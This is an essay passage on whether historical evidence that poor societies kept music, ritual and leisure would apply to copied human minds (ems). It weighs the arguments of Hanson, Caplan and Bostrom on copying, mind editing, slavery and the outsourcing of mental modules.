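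A love of music would still be genuine if it had evolved through courtship. Value erosion concerns whatever people care about for its own sake, whether or not caring about it was once useful, so the objection doesn't show that poor people had no such values. In the demanding communes, the usefulness of ritual may even have depended on people valuing it for its own sake, since someone who prayed only to share the harvest would have found the prayers too tedious.

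Usefulness affects how safe a value is. Poverty and competition won't threaten something people love if it is also useful. People may go on loving it long after it stops being useful, but selection will no longer favor it. For example, sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and couples who can now reliably prevent pregnancy haven't lost interest in sex. But the pill has been available for less than seventy years, or about three generations, which is far too short for selection to have had much effect.

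## Does the historical record apply to copied minds?

People have had the pill for only three generations, too few for selection to have changed what they want, but copied minds (ems) could go through three generations of copying in an afternoon. Ems would start out with the tastes of the people they were copied from, so we should be able to learn something about them from evidence about poor people in the past. How much we can learn depends on how far the ems' world would differ from a village or a forager camp.

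### More hymns, less art

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that ems would have lives outside work, despite low wages and twelve-hour days. They would still tell stories and form couples. Like farmers, they would value honour, hierarchy, religion and hard work more than people in rich countries do now, and value sharing, travel, leisure and variety less. Religion and public ritual would recover from their recent decline, perhaps with more group singing. Ems would show off less, because they would be poorer and know one another better.

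Hanson thinks the brain is too complicated for ems to lose any large human capacity completely. He considers "reduced inclinations, such as for art, sex, or parenting" more likely. So he forecasts partial erosion, in which art survives but takes up less of ems' lives.

Parenting would shrink in an em economy because minds can be copied, not because ems are poor. One em could grow up and learn a trade, and a million copies could then start work with memories of that childhood, so the economy would need hardly any parents. Parental love stayed useful in past societies because they needed most adults to raise children.

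The prediction of farmer-like values is less certain than the prediction of low wages. In Hanson's account, fear helped make farmers conform and worship. But his ems never go hungry or fall ill, and he expects them to fear the end of one copy much less than humans fear death. They could also borrow from their clan, the group of all copies descended from one person, and in Indonesia, hardship had much less effect on Koran study where people could get credit. Hanson also points out that productive people today tend to be religious. If employers copied such people, ems would be more religious even without fear.

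### Copying in moments

In England, population responded so weakly to income that wages could stay above subsistence for centuries. Em wages could not stay above subsistence that long unless productivity grew as fast as factories could produce ems. Even Caplan accepts this part of the argument. On Econlib he called the Malthusian model a "colossal failure" for biological humans in recent centuries, but wrote that it would apply once people could copy minds like software.

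Selection would speed up even more. In the earlier example, families who skipped festivals took 23,000 years to grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of ems have no interest in music and are slightly cheaper to employ. Employers run this type on every new machine and leave the existing ems in place. The unmusical type reaches 99 per cent when the population has grown 99-fold, which takes just under seven doublings, or about seven months at Hanson's estimate of one doubling a month. Caplan finds this growth rate absurd, but even if the em economy took fifteen years to double, as the industrial economy has, the change would take about a century.

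Copying also removes the imperfect inheritance of tastes that could protect festivals in the past, when some children of thrifty families grew up to join the festival-goers. An em copy starts with exactly the same tastes as its original. It could still take up the guitar later, but an employer who disliked the result could go back to an earlier copy. Hanson expects something similar for lovesick ems, whose owners or clans might replace them with versions saved before they fell in love.

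Fatigue may not protect leisure for minds that can be copied. Hanson, in *Boost For Being Best*, supposes that ems are most productive when they work 70 hours a week and take a six-minute break every hour. If they sleep eight hours a night, that leaves 42 waking hours a week in which more work would gain an employer nothing. An employer could avoid paying for those hours by copying a rested em in the morning and ending the copy in the evening. Hanson calls such short-lived copies spurs and expects them to do most of the work, because they would cut costs by a factor of two or three.

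Suppose an em spends twelve hours at leisure and then makes a hundred spurs, who each work for eight hours and end. Only 12 of the 812 hours, or 1.5 per cent, are leisure, although every spur remembers having just had time off. In past societies, only the person who had the time off could remember having it. Asking ems about their lives would therefore suggest much more leisure than observing them at random moments, as anthropologists observed the Hadza. Random observation is the right method if what matters is how much time people spend on things they value.

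The foragers told stories by the fire in the evening, when nobody could hunt anyway. Ems have no equivalent of those hours either, because somebody has to pay for the hardware they run on while they tell stories.

How much ems could afford depends on how close wages are to subsistence. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* criticises Hanson for not making clear whether wages would be 50 per cent or 1 per cent above that level. An anonymous commenter on the review guesses 10 per cent. That is close to the festival budget in the earlier example, but an em could spend it on festivals only if no rival offered to do the same job for less. Hanson calculates that the most productive clan could take about 20 minutes more leisure a day than the amount that maximises output before the second-best clan undercut it. He considers this an underestimate, but an em would still have to outperform its rivals to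 get the extra rest that an English labourer could take after a plague because labour was scarce.

Copying protects culture in one respect. Hanson's ems could save a copy of themselves every five minutes they experience. If the last em who knew a lullaby stopped singing it, someone could run an old copy and learn it again. The Northern Aché had no saved copies to learn from. Assadi similarly suggests that a civilisation run by artificial minds could store its values without copying errors and undo later changes. This would help only if somebody with the power to restore the old values still wanted them.

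### Whom would employers copy?

Hanson expects most ems to descend from about a thousand people, or one in eight million of those now alive. Such narrow selection makes Caplan's objection that employers would pick docile workaholics very important. Even if ordinary villagers always found time to dance, we can't assume that a group selected this narrowly would.

Caplan (2016) later set out the argument in steps. Most people wouldn't regard ems as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Owners would decide which brains to copy, and would choose docile ones. They could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, see how much they achieved, and then demand as much from all the others. Most ems would end up "effectively slaves with little human personality". In another post, Caplan (2016) explained that a docile slave is more profitable because the owner needn't spend money on frightening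 him. Caplan isn't distressed by this prospect because he doubts ems would be conscious.

Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. They were still similar enough to people today for comparisons to be useful, so he thinks ems who work somewhat harder would be too. *My Caplan Turing Test* argues that docility doesn't describe today's most productive workers and doesn't suit jobs that require initiative or persuasion. The first people to be copied would also have some bargaining power. Early scans would destroy the brain, Hanson notes in *Caplan Debate Status*, so volunteers would be unlikely to agree to one if they expected to wake up as slaves.

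Hanson's historical argument about slavery is weaker. In *The Future of Slavery*, he says that slaves were usually a minority and made up about 10 per cent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that parts of this historical review were wrong. In the slave states of 1860, the true share was about a third. Hanson also notes that if a single productive em became a slave, its copies could fill every job where slavery was profitable. The number of people enslaved in the past is therefore weak evidence about how many ems would be.

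His economic argument is better. A free em would earn little more than it cost to run, so an owner would have almost no surplus to take. An owner could still profit if threats got more work out of an em, but the two economists disagree about whether they would. Caplan (2016) says research on motivation mostly covers workers who are free to quit, and cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did difficult work quickly in fear of their lives. He adds that past slave owners offered rewards partly because they couldn't tell how much a slave was able to do, whereas an em's owner could find out by testing copies.

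Such tests would work well for a repetitive task but less well for a manager who spends years on a problem nobody has solved before. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, pointed out that human owners would also find fast ems hard to supervise. At a thousand times human speed, an em would work for nearly three years between daily checks. Owners could put other ems in charge, but they would have to trust those ems.

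To find out how much of the book depends on this dispute, Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan judged 80 per cent of what he checked to be wrong. Hanson, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, counted 12 real disagreements among 19 claims, and found that six of those disagreements arose only because Caplan expected ems to be like robots. Both men agree that employers would select for productivity. If Hanson is right about what makes people productive, ems would resemble billionaires and Olympic champions, who have friends, jokes and marriages. But those people are unusually willing to give up leisure for success, so peasants and foragers would be a poor guide to how ems spent their time.

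Caplan's other complaint was that parents would find no comfort in the fact that poverty used to be normal. Hanson replied that calling a fact "worth remembering" means that it may change how people think about the future, not that they shouldn't worry. The fact is even less comforting because few people would have descendants in the em world, whereas peasants at least had children to inherit their poverty.

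### Editing what people want

Old preferences seem to have outlasted thousands of years of farming and could limit production. Hanson argues in *Self-Control Is Slavery* that factory-like methods could have made farming much more productive long ago, but that it took slavery to put them into practice. In his view, ten thousand years of Malthusian competition didn't spread these methods because most people had too little self-control and hated being dominated. It is debatable how many crops the methods would have suited. But if the argument is even partly right, human nature spared people some of the work that they would otherwise have had to do to compete.

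Editing could remove this protection. Assadi suggests that digital minds might evolve to concentrate better, enjoy work more or be more afraid of doing it badly, and might lose traits that no longer served a purpose, as whales lost their feet. A researcher could try a change on one copy, discard that copy if the change failed, and otherwise sell the change to a whole industry. This would be faster than natural selection, which requires useful mutations to arise and their carriers to have children.

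Hanson assumes only a limited set of tweaks would be possible at first, because nobody would understand the brain well enough to redesign it. In the *Variations* chapter of *The Age of Em*, he expects the set to grow slowly after an initial burst and perhaps to add little value. He also assumed other artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, which makes this assumption look doubtful. Capable AI might also help researchers work out how to edit ems.

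Scott Alexander, who invented the island of rats, reviewed the book and expected much more drastic editing. He thought employers would greatly reduce ems' sexual desire "about ten minutes" after the age of em began, and would drug ems until they could think only about the task in hand. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this underestimates how useful human habits are. He argued that breaks make even motivated workers more productive, that letting the mind wander helps workers notice problems they weren't asked to look for, and that love can strengthen working relationships.

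This reply is a reason to think mindless drudgery is less likely, but it applies only to the parts of mental life that are useful at work. An employer has reason to keep a daydream that reveals a mistake in the accounts, but not one that turns into a tune, and in the past nobody could keep one kind without the other.

### Life without courtship or display

Bostrom considers whether ems might keep art and play as costly signals, and gives three reasons for doubt. Many extravagant displays in nature serve to attract mates, but ems could reproduce without sex. They could also prove their qualities with fewer resources. Lenders trust bank statements more than expensive watches, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly. Finally, even if ems needed displays, these might have no more value in themselves than a toad's croak.

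The first reason is less worrying than it sounds because there is little evidence that music evolved mainly for courtship. If music lasted for other reasons, it could survive the end of courtship. Hanson expects the desire for sex and romance to persist in any case, though some ems might suppress it.

Auditing is a greater threat, especially to ritual. In the invented commune, the rituals kept sceptics out but burdened each believer as much as 40 days of work. A commune that could inspect its applicants' minds could admit the same believers without the rituals, sparing each of them that burden. Hanson's ems could read only the surface of one another's minds, but they could test a colleague's loyalty by placing him in a simulation that he couldn't tell from reality.

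This seems to contradict Hanson's prediction of more ritual, but rituals may create loyalty as well as demonstrate it. If singing together makes team members trust one another, an audit that measures their trust can't replace the singing. Ems would then have reason to keep the enjoyable parts of ritual and drop the parts that demonstrated loyalty only because they were unpleasant.

### Minds in pieces

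The scenario that Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers" has less historical precedent than any of these changes. Researchers learn to separate uploaded minds into modules, such as arithmetic and language, and to connect modules from different people. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they spread. An upload stops doing its own accounts because a specialised module does them better, then uses another module to put its thoughts into words, and finally lets a third make its personal decisions. More efficient competitors gradually replace uploads that insist on doing everything themselves.

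What remains might be very intelligent without being conscious. Bostrom calls such a world an uninhabited society. It could be immensely rich, with nobody there to benefit.

Specialisation is the closest historical comparison, but it isn't very close. A townsman who bought his bread might forget how to bake, but he still tasted the bread. A landlord who wanted a ploughman's strength had to feed the whole man, including traits the landlord had no use for, such as a fondness for singing. Every society in the historical record depended on whole people, however badly it treated them, so the record can't show what competition would do if employers could buy the useful parts of a mind separately.

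It may not be possible to strip copied minds down to the parts that do useful work. Bostrom allows that an arithmetic module might work well only with the language module it developed alongside, so that the most efficient unit would still be about as large as a human mind. Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) lists an inability to become mindless outsourcers among the limits that might preserve human nature. When a reader of Caplan's review on Econlib suggested keeping an em's intellect and deleting its self-awareness, Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this. His answer is a good reason to expect copied minds to be whole at first, but not indefinitely.

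### Which findings carry over?

The answer depends mostly on whether anyone can redesign minds. The table's middle column assumes Hanson's limited tweaks, and the last column assumes that employers can remove a taste or sell a mental module separately.

| Historical finding | If minds stay roughly human | If people can redesign minds |
|---|---|---|
| Poor people sing, worship and celebrate | Carries over, but ems have fewer idle hours | Fails, because employers can remove the desire |
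| Preferences outlast thousands of years of contrary behaviour | Carries over for each clan, but employers can stop copying a clan | Fails |
| Selection against slightly wasteful habits is very slow | Fails, because copying is fast and exact | Fails |
| Small groups can lose skills by accident | Mostly fails, because ems keep archives | Mostly fails |
| A costly taste can last at subsistence if everyone shares it | Carries over | Carries over, but one defector can multiply very quickly |
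| Useful practices survive | Carries over, though audits and credit replace some uses | Only the useful function survives, perhaps without anyone who enjoys it |
| Rules can protect a costly practice | Carries over | Carries over if the people enforcing the rules keep their own values |

Rules are the only protection in the table that could work about as well for redesigned minds as for human ones. Bostrom proposes taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy life. He thinks these measures would last only under a single authority without outside rivals.

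The medieval church calendar was a modest example of such a rule. Rival kingdoms in western Europe belonged to the same church and kept many of the same holy days, so none gained much advantage by resting less than its neighbours. After the Reformation some states kept far fewer holy days, but the resulting pressure took two centuries to reach the Austrian peasants' feasts. A population of ems that doubled every month would have far less time to agree on a new rule.
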